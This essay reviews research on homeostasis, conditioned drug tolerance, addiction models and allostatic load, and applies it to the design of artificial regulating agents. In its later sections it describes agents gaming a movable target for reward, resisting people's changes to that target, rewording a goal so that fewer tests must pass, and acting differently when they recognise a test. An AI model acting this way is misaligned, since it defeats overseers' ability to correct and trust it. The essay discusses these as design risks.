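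Ethanol lowers an animal's body temperature, but the effect weakens with repeated doses. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, animals received an injection of ethanol after a distinctive cue once a day for eight days. Their temperature, measured 30, 60, 90 and 120 minutes after each injection, dropped significantly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared by the eighth. On the ninth day, the animals got the cue but no ethanol, and their temperature rose significantly above normal. They had learned to counteract the drug as soon as the cue appeared, so reduced sensitivity alone could not explain their tolerance. Four sessions of the cue without ethanol weakened this response, and the next dose of ethanol had a stronger cooling effect again.

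A simple learning rule, with invented numbers, produces the same pattern. Suppose the ethanol lowers body temperature by $d = 2$°C and the learned response raises it by $w$. Each day, the response changes by 40% of the remaining error:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + 0.4\,(d - w)$$

The drop in temperature is 2°C on the first day, 1.2°C on the second and less than 0.1°C on the eighth. By then $w$ has grown to almost 2°C, so the cue alone causes an overshoot nearly as large as the original drop. In a real animal, feedback would reduce this overshoot. On days without ethanol $d$ is zero, and four such days shrink $w$ to about 0.25°C. The next injection then lowers the temperature by 1.75°C.

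Under this rule, an animal learns only from errors it has experienced. *The importance of experience in the development of tolerance* describes a test of that idea. For five days, some mice received ethanol in chambers at about 36°C, which kept their bodies from cooling, and others received it at about 24°C. On the sixth day, all of them received ethanol at the lower temperature. The mice from the warm chambers showed no tolerance and cooled significantly more than the others. Similarly, if a safety system cancelled every disturbance during an artificial agent's training, the agent could have no errors to learn from and be unprepared if the system later failed.

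Keramati and Gutkin reproduced the ethanol experiment with their homeostatic learner. In each trial, a simulated agent saw the cue and chose to start a warming response or do nothing. A forced drop in temperature followed an hour later. The agent valued each choice by the discounted reductions in drive over the next 24 hours. The warming response partly cancelled the drop, so doing nothing led to a larger punishment. On average, 500 agents learned to choose the response more often over time, and their temperatures deviated less. If the cue then came without ethanol, the response pushed the temperature above its set point, as in the real animals.

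The programmers supplied both the warming response and its size, so the agent only had to learn when to use it. Keramati and Gutkin say their theory differs from allostasis in predicting that animals can learn deliberate preparations, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a cue signals cold. They describe anticipation in allostasis as purely reflexive. That description doesn't fit Sterling's 2012 account, in which animals move somewhere warmer before they cool.

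Even a surprise that carries no information about a drug can disrupt learned tolerance to it. *Attenuation of ethanol tolerance by a novel stimulus* reports on rats so tolerant that ethanol no longer lowered their body temperature. When a bright strobe light, which had nothing to do with ethanol, came on after the injection, their temperature fell sharply.

In *Taste cues control ethanol-induced conditioned taste avoidance but not conditioned tolerance*, Cunningham and Hallett gave rats one flavor before ethanol and another before saline, 16 times each. The rats learned to avoid the flavor that came before ethanol, and they became tolerant to ethanol, but their tolerance was the same with either flavor. They had evidently learned what the flavor predicted, yet this did not affect their temperature regulation. They may have relied on other cues, such as the first effects of the drug itself,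 which Ramsay and Woods consider a common and neglected kind of signal. For an artificial agent, this suggests checking whether learned information reaches the part that needs it.

### Heroin without the usual cues

With heroin, a missing cue can be fatal. Siegel, Hinson and colleagues (1982), in *Heroin "Overdose" Death*, gave rats increasing doses of heroin in one environment and injections of saline in another. They then gave all of the rats a large dose, half of them in each place. A control group had visited both environments but had never received an opioid. Ramsay and Woods report the death rates:

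| Earlier experience | Place of the large dose | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Heroin | Where the rats had always received heroin | 32.4% |
| Heroin | Where they had received only saline | 64.3% |
| No opioid | — | 96.4% |

The two groups of experienced rats had the same drug history, so the difference in their death rates came from the place. Opioids kill by suppressing breathing, and the usual explanation is that the surroundings where the rats usually received heroin triggered a learned response that opposed this effect. Prior heroin exposure also gave some protection in the other environment. About half of the total reduction in deaths depended on the place, and the rest could have come from tolerance that needs no cue or from cues common to both places, such as the injection. The rats knew the other environment well, so novelty cannot explain the extra deaths there, and they may have learned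 to expect no heroin in it.

In *The Heroin Overdose Mystery* (2016), Siegel applied this explanation to people. Heroin deaths in the United States more than tripled from 2010 to 2014, to almost 11,000 a year, and Siegel argued that many victims had taken doses that should not have killed someone with their tolerance. According to *A case report* (2005), Siegel had earlier interviewed ten people who survived overdoses, seven of whom had taken the drug in unusual circumstances. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from rats. The interviews can't show how much the circumstances raised the risk, because they weren't compared with how often users inject in unusual circumstances without overdosing. People also overdose because street heroin varies in strength, or because they mix drugs or return to their old dose after a break.

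The heroin experiment also shows a danger of the smaller reserves that Sterling counted among the advantages of prediction. Prediction lets an experienced user survive doses that would kill a beginner, so the user comes to depend on the prediction being right. Similarly, if the water-storing agent forecasts droughts well for years, its operators may save money by keeping fewer tanks full. When the forecast eventually fails, the shortage will be worse than if the agent had never made forecasts. Designers should therefore keep reserves large enough for the agent to manage by feedback alone.

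### Reactive and predictive agents

Two recent simulations are relevant to whether allostatic regulation helps artificial agents, although neither isolates the effect of prediction. Khan (2025), in *[Social] Allostasis*, put six simulated animals in a small world where they needed food and contact with one another. Homeostatic agents had fixed set points of 0.7 for energy and 0.8 for contact. In allostatic agents, a signal $C$, modelled on the stress hormone cortisol, also changed the set point for energy, $I$:

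$$\frac{dI}{dt} = -2\,\frac{dC}{dt} + 0.001\,(0.7 - I)$$

The signal rose when an agent's needs went unmet and when it saw little food or company. A rise of 0.05 in $C$ lowered the set point by 0.1, and the set point then drifted slowly back toward 0.7. It could not fall below 0.5. A third type, the social allostatic agent, had a second signal modelled on the hormone oxytocin. Friendly contact raised this signal, which made the agent harder to stress and less sensitive to differences in rank.

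Khan tested each type of agent in three worlds, one with a constant four items of food, one that moved gradually between four and one, and one that switched abruptly between four and one. Each combination had 24 runs of 30,000 steps. On average, allostatic agents lived 13.15% longer than homeostatic ones, though this estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.3% to 25.95%. Social allostatic agents lived 29.31% longer than homeostatic ones and 19.20% longer than allostatic ones. The differences grew as the food supply became more variable.

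These agents regulated themselves differently, but they did not clearly predict anything, since the signal $C$ responded only to current needs and scarcity. Khan reasonably describes it as a kind of embodied memory, but the experiment mainly tests a movable set point. Only the social allostatic agents stayed significantly closer to their set points than homeostatic ones, and a lower set point makes an energy shortage look smaller even if the agent has no more energy. Khan acknowledges that the model leaves out the wear and tear of constant adaptation, so it may overstate the gains in lifespan.

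In *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability*, Hayes (2026) looked for predictions inside trained agents. The agents had 40 steps to consume three resources on a 7 × 7 grid while avoiding three threats and managing their energy. They sensed only the rough direction of the nearest resource and threat, their energy, the time, and whether they were standing on a resource. An agent fully succeeded if it consumed all three resources, hit fewer than three threats and wasted few attempts to consume. Some agents used a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and others used spiking networks, whose units build up charge and fire in pulses. Both kinds also received a fading trace of recent observations.

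In the standard version of the task, the best agent succeeded 98% of the time. This fell to 41% when the contact sensor lagged by two steps and to 26% without that sensor. Overall, the learned agents did much better than a simple hand-written rule on the harder versions, but the rule did best under one combination of stresses, with 12% success.

Hayes then tested whether an agent's internal state early in an episode could be used to predict whether it would succeed later. The score is the chance that a statistical test ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best agent scored 0.802. Predictions of specific events in the next five steps were weaker, at 0.60 for reaching a resource, 0.65 for consuming one and 0.58 for hitting a threat. Hayes concludes that the agents represent broad situations, such as running low on energy, more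 than exact future events.

Even this modest conclusion needs some caution. Averaged across agents, internal activity predicted later success with a score of 0.760, but the agents' current observations alone scored 0.757. Much of the apparent foresight may therefore be visible in what the agent sees. Hayes also switched off parts of the trained agents to find out which ones they depended on:

| Change to the trained agent | Change in success rate (percentage points) |
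|---|---|
| Spiking units lose their stored charge | −44.7 |
| Contact sensor off | −37.3 |
| Trace of recent observations off | −31.3 |
| Network memory reset at every step | −21.4 |
| Allostatic modulation off | −3.8 |

The finished agents relied heavily on memory and sensing, but hardly at all on the mechanism called allostatic, which adjusted the network's activity to the agent's energy. These results apply only to the finished agents, because agents trained without one of these parts might have learned to compensate for its absence. A more direct test of prediction would compare two agents with the same sensors, memory and effectors, only one of which could act on forecasts, and then change what the cues meant.

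### Active inference and an interoceptive architecture

Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, explains all regulation in terms of prediction. An agent's model predicts its sensations, including those from inside its body, and gives high probability to the conditions the agent needs. The agent then acts to make the predictions come true. In effect, an animal predicts that it will be warm, and it shivers or moves to make that happen. The agent tries to keep surprise low. Surprise is $-\ln p(H)$, where $p(H)$ is the probability its model gives to an internal state $H$. This matches the reading of Keramati and Gutkin's drive as a measure of how unusual a state is. If the expected temperatures form a bell curve around 37°C with a standard deviation of 0.5°C, a deviation of 1°C adds 2 to the surprise and a deviation of 2°C adds 8, so the penalty grows with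 the square of the deviation.

An agent usually can't calculate surprise exactly, so it minimizes an upper bound called free energy. It compares plans by their expected free energy, which also favors plans that reduce its uncertainty. Active inference therefore gives an agent bounded targets and a reason to explore, but the agent still optimizes a single number. Khan objects that the agent has to maintain and update a detailed model, which takes a lot of computation.

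Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, proposes a different way to combine feedback, prediction and exploration. Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal state. A homeostatic module penalizes internal variables, such as energy or temperature, for leaving their preferred ranges. An allostatic module forecasts trouble over the next $H$ steps:

$$g_t = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{t+H} \gamma^{\tau-t}\, w^{\top}\phi(v_\tau, \hat{s}_\tau, \hat{a}_\tau)\right]$$

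Here $v$ stands for the internal variables, and $\hat{s}$ and $\hat{a}$ for the predicted situations and actions. The function $\phi$ picks out warning signs, such as a variable nearing its limit, and $w$ weights them. A high $g_t$ makes the agent more cautious or prompts it to gather information, but the agent does not try to minimize $g_t$ itself. A third module encourages exploration. The agent then chooses the action with the highest weighted total:

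$$w_H R_H + w_A R_A + w_E R_E, \qquad w_H + w_A + w_E = 1$$

Each $R$ is one module's score for an action, and the weights change with the agent's condition. This proposal has not been tested. Candia-Rivera writes that the homeostatic module imposes hard limits, but the formula is a weighted total, so the other modules can outweigh it. Suppose the homeostatic weight is 0.8 and the other two are 0.1 each. An action that scores −1 on the homeostatic module, +10 on the exploration module and 0 on the third totals 0.2, so the agent would choose it over an action that scores 0 on all three. The limits would be hard only if the agent ruled out dangerous actions before adding up the scores.

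An agent that relies on forecasts is safer if its feedback has its own direct connection to the effectors, as in the cow and the invented body. A measured deviation then triggers a correction whatever the forecast was. Feedback can also improve the forecasts. In the invented body, when the extra heat is 5 units too high, sweating removes about 4.6 units, which is nearly the whole error. An agent can record the size of these corrections and use it to adjust its next prediction, and its operators can use the same record to notice that familiar cues have stopped being reliable.

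## Targets that shift and corrections that persist

A regulator that acts on forecasts can keep the same targets and just pursue them earlier. Bodies also change their targets, a process Mrosovsky called rheostasis. He called a shift programmed if it comes at a certain stage of life or time of year regardless of conditions, and reactive if it responds to an event that may never happen. Fattening before migration is programmed, while fever is reactive.

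### Useful shifts

White-crowned sparrows put on fat before they migrate. When experimenters temporarily withheld food, the sparrows later gained weight faster than is normal for the season and caught up with birds that had not been deprived. Sparrows can therefore gain weight faster than they usually do, which suggests that they are following a target that rises gradually.

A junglefowl hen's target weight falls while she sits on her eggs. She eats little and loses weight even if food is within reach of the nest. After six days without food, hens ate more than usual, but only until they reached the weight expected at that stage of incubation. The falling target lets a hen stay on her eggs without hunger driving her off, but if the fast goes on too long, she abandons the nest.

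Fever begins when immune signals reach the hypothalamus and trigger the production of prostaglandin E2. *Integrating reflex, feedback, and prediction* explains that prostaglandin E2 acts on temperature-sensitive neurons, and the body then responds to 37°C as if it were too cold. Animals that can't heat themselves from within also get fevers. Desert iguanas normally keep their bodies near 38°C by moving toward and away from a heat lamp. After being injected with bacteria, they spent more time under the lamp and warmed to about 41°C. Infected iguanas were more likely to die if experimenters kept them from warming up or gave them a fever-reducing drug.

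The best direction for a shift can depend on the animal. Healthy newborn mice settle in places at about 35°C. In an experiment Mrosovsky describes, infected newborns moved to places near 32°C, and infected mice survived longer at 32°C than at 35°C. The researchers suggested that a fever may require too much energy for such a small animal.

### Gordon's test

A fever and overheating both raise body temperature, so Christopher Gordon, who studied temperature regulation, proposed telling them apart by what the effectors do. If the effectors oppose the change, something has forced the variable away from its defended level. If they promote it, the body is regulating toward a new level.

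The same test could work on an artificial agent because it requires only a record of the agent's behavior. Suppose the water-storing agent's stock falls from 50 tanks to 45. If the agent is running its pumps harder than before, a leak or a drought probably caused the drop. If it has switched off the pumps and opened a drain, its target has probably fallen. Testers could check by starting simulated copies of the agent with 40, 45, 50 and 55 tanks and finding the level at which they switch from filling to draining. The sparrow experiment used the same logic, but testers can restart an agent from exactly the same state as often as they like and log everything it does.

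*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) revives a principle from early cybernetics that supports this approach. Systematically varying a system's inputs and watching its outputs can reveal enough to control it, even when its workings are hidden. The paper recommends this to agents for learning about their surroundings, but people can also apply it to agents. However, an agent without a suitable effector will not respond whether or not its target has moved, and a capable agent, unlike an iguana, might recognize the test and behave differently.

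### Two accounts of high blood pressure

Sterling holds that the brain raises blood pressure to meet an expected need, which makes long-lasting high pressure a regulated change. The brain uses nerve signals, hormones and appetite, which work on different time scales. When a person's pressure is already high, craving salt supports the change, much as shivering helps raise body temperature at the start of a fever.

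Ramsay and Woods describe a rival account that has no target. Stress alters several effectors, and blood pressure settles at a new balance point without the brain having to predict anything.

These accounts are hard to tell apart. Both predict some reaction against a drug that lowers the pressure, either because the brain defends the level it has predicted or because separate loops respond to the drop. They differ more clearly when a person's expectations change but the actual demands don't. Sterling's account implies that the pressure should then change too, while the balance-point account makes no such prediction.

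Sterling also describes how a response can create a need for more of itself. In people who constantly eat rich food, insulin stays high for so long that the body eventually needs even more of it.

### Corrections that overshoot

Opioids dull pain, but under some conditions they can eventually increase it. Bruins Slot, Pauwels and Colpaert (2002), in *Sign-reversal during persistent activation in mu-opioid signal transduction*, implanted 14 rats with pumps that released the opioid fentanyl at a constant rate for two weeks, and another 13 with pumps that released saline. The researchers measured how much pressure on a paw made a rat cry out. At first, the rats on fentanyl could bear more pressure than the controls, but later they could bear less, even though the pumps were still releasing the same dose.

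Withdrawal can't explain this. Withdrawal happens when the level of a drug in the body falls and the body's opposing response outlasts the drug. Rats given separate injections might go through a small withdrawal between doses, but a constant infusion leaves no such gaps. Ordinary tolerance can't explain it either, because tolerance would only bring the rats back to normal sensitivity.

An invented example shows how the three differ. Suppose the body slowly builds up an opposing response that is 1.2 times as strong as the drug's own effect:

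| Stage | Drug's effect | Opposing response | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dose | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Same dose, after adapting | 10 | −12 | −2 |
| Dose just doubled | 20 | −12 | 8 |
| Doubled dose, after adapting | 20 | −24 | −4 |
| Drug just stopped | 0 | −24 | −24 |

The last row shows withdrawal, and the second row shows a sign reversal. If the opposing response only matched the drug's effect, the net effect in the second row would be 0, which is full tolerance. Bruins Slot and colleagues had predicted the reversal from a more detailed model, in which cells respond to the difference between a signal and the moving average of past activity. The reversal appeared only under some of the model's settings.

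The evidence in people is less clear. Ramsay and Woods cite reports that long-term users of methadone, another opioid, are most sensitive to pain when the drug in their blood is at its peak, which is the opposite of what withdrawal would produce. But nobody assigned these people to opioid use at random, so they may have differed from other people beforehand. *Remifentanil-induced hyperalgesia in healthy volunteers*, which pooled nine trials of remifentanil with 122 participants in total, found that pain after the drug stopped was no worse than before it began. Those trials measured pain after withdrawal, so they do not test whether a reversal can occur during continuous use. In patients, increased sensitivity is also hard to distinguish from tolerance, withdrawal or a worsening of the original condition, and according to *Individualizing Perioperative Analgesia*, no routine test around the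 time of surgery can tell them apart.

Changes in body temperature can reverse in a similar way. In *Concentration-related metabolic rate and behavioral thermoregulatory adaptations to serial administrations* (Kaiyala and Ramsay, 2018), six groups of 12 rats each breathed a different concentration of nitrous oxide (laughing gas), from 0% to 75%, in 12 three-hour sessions. At 45% and above, the gas cooled the rats in the early sessions but warmed them in the later ones, mainly because they had begun to produce more heat. Relative to the control group, rats at the highest concentration were 2.18°C warmer in the last session than in the first.

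The experimenters then put the rats in an alley that was 8°C at one end and 38°C at the other. While breathing the gas at these concentrations, the rats moved to cooler places but still became somewhat too warm. Gordon's test gives a mixed result here, because the rats' heat production promoted the warming while their behavior opposed it, and a single new target would not explain both. Kaiyala and Ramsay think that the two kinds of effector had stopped working together, although the rats also ran around more in the alley, which may have added to their heat. Diagnosing a similar problem in an artificial agent would require checking all its effectors, because someone who checked only one could conclude that the target had moved when the control loops were in conflict.

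It isn't known whether people would show the same reversal. *Nitrous oxide consistently attenuates thermogenic and thermoperceptual responses to repetitive cold stress* reports that people who repeatedly breathed 30% nitrous oxide in the cold over about ten hours did not adapt to it. But the rats' sessions were spread over four weeks, and their reversal was clear only at higher concentrations.

A correction can also continue after the disturbance has gone. The drug furosemide makes the kidneys lose sodium, and rats given it compensate by drinking salt solutions that they normally avoid as too strong. After several rounds of this, many rats consumed too much salt for the rest of their lives. This might have begun as a reasonable prediction, because an animal that has repeatedly lost salt without warning has some reason to expect more losses, but the behavior persisted after the losses stopped.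 In *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline*, a single day with only strong salt water to drink caused a lasting reduction in salt appetite.

### The addiction spiral

George Koob and Michel Le Moal think that addiction develops when corrections of this kind accumulate. Koob (2013), in *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder*, builds on an older theory that every strong emotion triggers an opposing one. The process has five steps:

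1. A drug causes pleasure, which appears soon after the dose and weakens with repeated use.
2. The brain produces an opposing, unpleasant response. It starts late, builds up and fades slowly, and grows with repetition. Part of it comes from reward circuits that have become less responsive, and part from stress systems that have become more active.
3. The user takes the drug again before this response has faded, so each new episode starts from a lower mood.
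4. The user now takes the drug partly to relieve distress, and the relief reinforces drug taking.
5. The extra drug strengthens the opposing response, and the cycle repeats from a lower level.

The invented example shows why a user might keep increasing the dose. Doubling it raises the net effect from −2 to 8, which feels like a solution, but after the body adapts, the net effect falls to −4, leaving the user worse off than before.

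Some of the best evidence comes from animals that can work for electrical stimulation of the brain's reward circuits. During withdrawal from cocaine, amphetamine, opioids, cannabis compounds, nicotine or alcohol, their reward threshold rises, meaning they will work only for stronger stimulation. Drugs that block a stress signal called CRF prevent this rise and also stop the compulsive drug taking that develops when animals have access for long periods. This supports the second step. But the threshold stayed raised for at most about a week, much less time than the lasting change Koob's theory proposes.

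A more basic problem is that most people who use drugs never become addicted. Lüscher, Robbins and Everitt (2020) note in *The transition to compulsion in addiction* that only a small proportion of repeated users become compulsive, and *Impact of the Aversive Effects of Drugs on Their Use and Abuse* estimates that 85 to 90% of users control their use. Exposure alone therefore can't explain addiction.

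Differences in how strongly bodies react may be part of the answer. In *Predicting Addictive Vulnerability*, some rats hardly cooled when they first breathed nitrous oxide because they quickly produced more heat. This stronger correction made them look insensitive to the drug. They later gave themselves more of the gas when they had the chance.

### A set point that cocaine raises

*Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) models escalating cocaine use with the homeostatic reward of Keramati and Gutkin. In the model, cocaine quickly raises an internal variable, perhaps one related to the effects of dopamine in the brain, and the dose is rewarding because it brings the variable closer to its set point. Each dose also raises the set point slightly, and time without cocaine slowly lowers it again. In Koob's theory the user's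 mood sinks below normal, while in this model the set point rises, but in both the gap that the drug seems to fill gets wider.

The model reproduces a well-known experiment in which rats that could take cocaine for one hour a day kept their intake low and steady, while the intake of rats with six hours a day gradually rose by 200%. Suppose, with invented rates, that the set point rises by 7 units for every hour with cocaine and falls by 1 unit for every hour without it. After one hour of access, the other 23 hours are more than enough to undo the rise. With three hours, the rise and the fall are both 21 units. With six hours, the set point rises by 42 units and falls by only 18, so it climbs by 24 units a day until it reaches a limit. In the simulations by Keramati and colleagues, the rise and fall also balanced at three hours. A rat with a higher set point needs more cocaine to stay at it,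 because the body eliminates the drug faster at higher concentrations.

Keramati and colleagues also tested Keramati and Gutkin's prediction of a burst of lever pressing. They let 21 rats take doses of 1 milligram for an hour, then cut the dose to 0.125 milligrams without signaling the change. As predicted, the first two intervals between the smaller doses were significantly shorter than the later ones.

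They also reanalyzed data from 17 other rats. The rats that would work for the smallest doses also tended to have the highest maximum rates of intake. This fits the idea that rats differ in their set points.

Both results support the idea that rats regulate cocaine around some level, but neither shows that cocaine *raises* that level. Keramati and colleagues left a more direct test for future work. If pressing the lever stops producing cocaine for ten days, rats eventually stop pressing, but the model implies that their set point stays high. Once cocaine is available again, their intake should return to its previous peak within one six-hour session.

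Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a computational process gone awry*, offered an explanation of addiction without a set point. In his model, animals learn from the difference between the reward they expect and the reward they get, which normally shrinks as their expectations improve. Redish proposed that drugs add a dopamine signal that learning can't cancel, so the animal keeps overvaluing whatever leads to the drug. This could explain why drug seeking grows, but it doesn't easily explain why rats take fewer doses when each dose is larger, so that their total intake hardly changes. Keramati and colleagues regard such regularities as evidence against theories based only on habit. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* questions whether models of this general kind match addiction as people live it, which can't be settled by how well a model fits data from rats pressing levers.

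### Who may move an agent's targets

A fixed target is predictable, and people can easily check whether an agent is meeting it. However, it may become unsuitable when conditions change. If a village doubles in size, an agent that keeps 40 to 60 tanks full will let the village run short of water while still meeting its objective. A movable target avoids this, but something has to determine when the target moves and for what purpose.

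For Sterling, regulation in an animal serves survival and reproduction. These two can conflict, as they do in some small Australian marsupials of the genus *Antechinus*. Mrosovsky describes how the males' stress hormones double in the mating season because the feedback that normally limits them stops working. The hormones probably help to fuel a few weeks of fighting and mating, but they also suppress the immune system and cause ulcers, and the males die. The shift makes sense for an animal that will almost certainly not live to another breeding season. An agent's targets can likewise adapt well to a purpose that its users do not share.

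The most cautious design lets only people change the targets. People keep control of the agent's purpose, but they have to notice when a target is outdated, and finding a better one can take a lot of work, as it did for Moskovitz and colleagues with their proxy points. People can save effort by writing a rule that moves the target within limits, as Khan did for the simulated allostatic animals.

Training can also set the targets, or the rules for moving them, much as evolution gave sparrows a target for body fat that rises before migration. Such rules can work well without supervision in conditions like those that shaped them. Ramsay and Woods suspect that many harmful shifts in people occur because purified drugs, rich food and plentiful salt are evolutionarily new. They cite a mathematical argument by Csete and Doyle that making complex systems robust to familiar disturbances also makes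 them fragile to unfamiliar ones. An agent trained in a narrow range of conditions could have the same weakness, and its designers may not know what rule it has learned.

Letting the agent choose its own targets allows the fastest adaptation, but it creates a problem with the reward. The proof that homeostatic reward keeps an agent near its set point assumed that the set point stays where it is. Suppose an agent's reward is the reduction in the distance between its stock and its target, and it can change the target:

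- If the reward ignores changes in the target, an agent with 50 tanks and a target of 50 can raise its target to 60, fill ten more tanks and earn 10 points. It can repeat this forever, so the objective is no longer bounded.
- If the reward includes changes in the target, raising the target loses the 10 points that filling the tanks will earn. But an agent with 40 tanks and a target of 50 can now earn 10 points just by lowering the target to 40.
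- If the agent judges every future outcome by its present target, neither trick works. However, it then has a reason to stop people from changing the target, because a future with 40 tanks looks 10 short to an agent that wants 50.

The cocaine model resembles the first case. A dose is rewarding because of what it does right away, and the greater need comes later.

Wang and colleagues propose a mixed design, called goal homeostasis, for language-model agents that carry out long tasks. Such an agent can lose track of its original instructions as error messages and intermediate results pile up. A fast inner loop holds the goal steady by regularly repeating the instructions, keeping an explicit list of goals and subgoals, and making a new plan when the agent is about to stray. If the agent keeps straying despite these corrections, a slow outer loop changes the goal itself. It can reword the goal,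 break it into new subgoals or ask a human supervisor. The idea comes from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who used "ultrastability" to mean a system's ability to change how it regulates itself when its usual corrections keep failing.

Separating the two loops is sensible because it keeps the agent from changing its goal over every small difficulty. But the design comes from a position paper by Wang and colleagues, and its trigger for the outer loop seems risky. An agent may keep failing because its goal is outdated or because it is hard. If a programming agent can't get its code to pass a set of tests, an outer loop that is free to reword the goal could reduce the number of tests required. Of the three options, only asking a supervisor leaves the decision with a person.

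Useful shifts in animals generally have a different trigger. A fever starts because the immune system has detected an infection, and a sparrow's fat target rises because migration is approaching. Neither animal had been failing to meet its old target. But in the cocaine model, the animal's own consumption moves the set point. This suggests that an agent's targets should depend on outside evidence of what people need, such as the number of households in the village, and never on the agent's own consumption or performance. Designers could also make any temporary target expire unless a person renews it, so that a correction doesn't outlast its cause the way the rats' appetite for salt did.

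## The accumulated cost of regulation

A correction can harm the body if it outlasts its cause. Even one that works properly can do harm if the body needs it too often. McEwen and Stellar call this allostatic load. In *Stress and the individual. Mechanisms leading to disease* (1993), they defined it as the cost of chronic exposure to fluctuating or heightened nervous and hormonal responses to repeated or lasting challenges that a person finds particularly stressful. Since the cost comes from the response, two people who face the same challenges can end up with different loads.

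*A Comprehensive Overview on Stress Neurobiology* (Godoy, Rossignoli and colleagues, 2018) recounts an older theory by Hans Selye, in which the body's response to stress passes through alarm and resistance and ends in exhaustion. In McEwen and Stellar's theory, the hormones that protect the body in an emergency can damage it while its defenses are still strong, so the damage does not require exhaustion.

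### Four patterns of overuse

The two main stress responses work at different speeds. The sympathetic nervous system releases adrenaline and related hormones within seconds, while a slower chain of signals from the brain makes the adrenal glands release cortisol. In a healthy response, both switch on when a threat appears and switch off when it ends. *Protective and Damaging Effects of Stress Mediators* (McEwen, 1998) describes four ways this can go wrong.

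One way regulation can harm the body is through repeated activation, in which each response is normal but there are too many of them. In monkeys and other primates, repeated rises in blood pressure over weeks and months speed up the hardening of the arteries.

When the body fails to adapt, it keeps reacting to a familiar challenge as if it were new. With practice, most people stop releasing extra cortisol when they speak in public, but about 10% release it every time.

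The response may also fail to shut off. Some people's blood pressure stays high for several hours after a stressful arithmetic test, and many of them have a parent with chronic high blood pressure. Long-lasting, moderately high cortisol slows bone formation, which is how McEwen explains the lower bone density of women with a history of depression.

Finally, one system may respond too weakly, causing others to overreact. Cortisol normally restrains inflammation, so Lewis rats, which inherit a weak cortisol response, are very prone to inflammatory and autoimmune disease. A low hormone level can therefore also be a sign of load.

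Load may also damage the regulator itself. The hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, is rich in cortisol receptors and helps switch off the cortisol response. Repeated stress makes some of its nerve cells lose branches. The loss is reversible if the stress is brief, but many months or years of stress can kill the cells. The damage could make the next response harder to stop, which would cause more damage. McEwen presents this spiral as a hypothesis. It occurs in only some aging rats, and the evidence in people was limited when he wrote.

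Anticipation also adds to the load, because worry can raise cortisol and adrenaline even if the feared event never happens. Sterling counted efficiency among the advantages of prediction, but a body that constantly prepares for trouble wastes resources on false alarms.

### When load becomes overload

Researchers use "overload" for the point where load becomes dangerous, but they define that point differently. *Allostatic Load and Its Impact on Health* (2020) places it where challenges exceed a person's ability to cope. Godoy and colleagues associate load with normal conditions and overload with disease. In *The concept of allostasis in biology and biomedicine*, McEwen and Wingfield define overload as a state in which serious disease can develop and distinguish two types.

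Type 1 overload occurs when an animal needs more energy than it can get, as might happen in a storm during the breeding season. The animal switches to an emergency mode, gives up activities such as breeding, and resumes normal life once its energy balance recovers. Type 2 overload occurs when food is plentiful but social conflict is lasting, as in human societies and among some captive animals. It triggers no escape response, and McEwen and Wingfield think that only learning or a change in the social structure can relieve it.

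Designers can easily make an artificial agent cut back when its battery is low. But an agent with a steady power supply could overuse its effectors for years without triggering that safeguard.

### Scoring wear in people

No instrument measures allostatic load directly, so researchers combine several indirect signs. The best-known early attempt used data from the MacArthur Studies of Successful Aging. As McEwen describes it, people scored one point for each of eight measures on which they were in the worst quarter of the group. High values counted as worst for six measures: systolic blood pressure, waist-to-hip ratio, long-term blood sugar, the ratio of total to HDL ("good") cholesterol, and overnight urine levels of cortisol and of adrenaline-type hormones. Low values counted as worst for HDL cholesterol itself and for DHEAS, an adrenal hormone that declines with age.

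At the start, people with better physical and mental functioning had lower scores. Over the next three years, people in this high-functioning group with higher scores were more likely to develop cardiovascular disease and significantly more likely to decline physically and mentally.

The scoring is simple but discards a lot of information. A person just inside the worst quarter gets the same point as someone with a dangerously extreme value. Because a quarter of the group gets a point on each of the eight measures, the average score is always $8 \times 0.25 = 2$, whether the group consists of athletes or hospital patients. Only high cortisol earns a point, so the score can also miss the weak cortisol response in McEwen's fourth pattern.

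Later studies linked such scores to death rates. *Allostatic load and subsequent all-cause mortality* followed 8,113 members of a British birth cohort, 132 of whom died. Compared with people who scored below 3, those who scored from 3 to below 5 died at 1.98 times the rate, and those who scored 5 or more died at 3.56 times the rate. These hazard ratios are not adjusted for differences such as smoking or income, but age can't explain them because everyone in a birth cohort is about the same age.

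A meta-analysis, *Allostatic Load and Mortality* (2022), found a smaller effect. It pooled ten studies of death from any cause and got a hazard ratio of 1.22, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.14 to 1.30. If 100 of every 1,000 people with low load died over some period, that ratio would imply about 121 deaths per 1,000 people with high load. For death from cardiovascular disease, six studies gave a ratio of 1.31 (1.10 to 1.57). Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, so the pooled figures are a rough average of different effects.

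### The search for a common index

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in how studies score allostatic load. *Towards a consensus definition of allostatic load* (McCrory, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2023) cites a review that found 51 different markers in 58 studies. Even 21 analyses of a single American health survey calculated allostatic load in 18 different ways.

McCrory and colleagues tried to settle which markers belong in the score. They combined data on 67,126 people aged 40 or over from 13 cohorts and tested 40 markers against three measures of health. The table gives the average difference between people in the worst quarter on a marker and everyone else, after adjusting for age and sex and, for most of the physical comparisons, height:

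| Marker | Grip strength (kg) | Walking speed (cm/s) | Odds of fair or poor self-rated health |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-reactive protein (inflammation) | −0.78 | −6.35 | 1.88 times |
| Resting heart rate | −0.45 | −3.43 | 1.56 times |
| HDL cholesterol | −0.09 | −5.04 | 1.65 times |
| Waist-to-height ratio | −0.52 | −10.11 | 2.11 times |
| Peak flow when breathing out | −2.09 | −10.27 | 2.07 times |
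| Cortisol | no association | no association | no association |

For HDL cholesterol and waist-to-height ratio, the difference in grip strength could be due to chance. Almost every cohort had data on the first four markers in the table and HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over two to three months. An index of these five predicted death about as well as longer lists, or better. Adding peak flow improved the index markedly, but fewer cohorts had measured peak flow.

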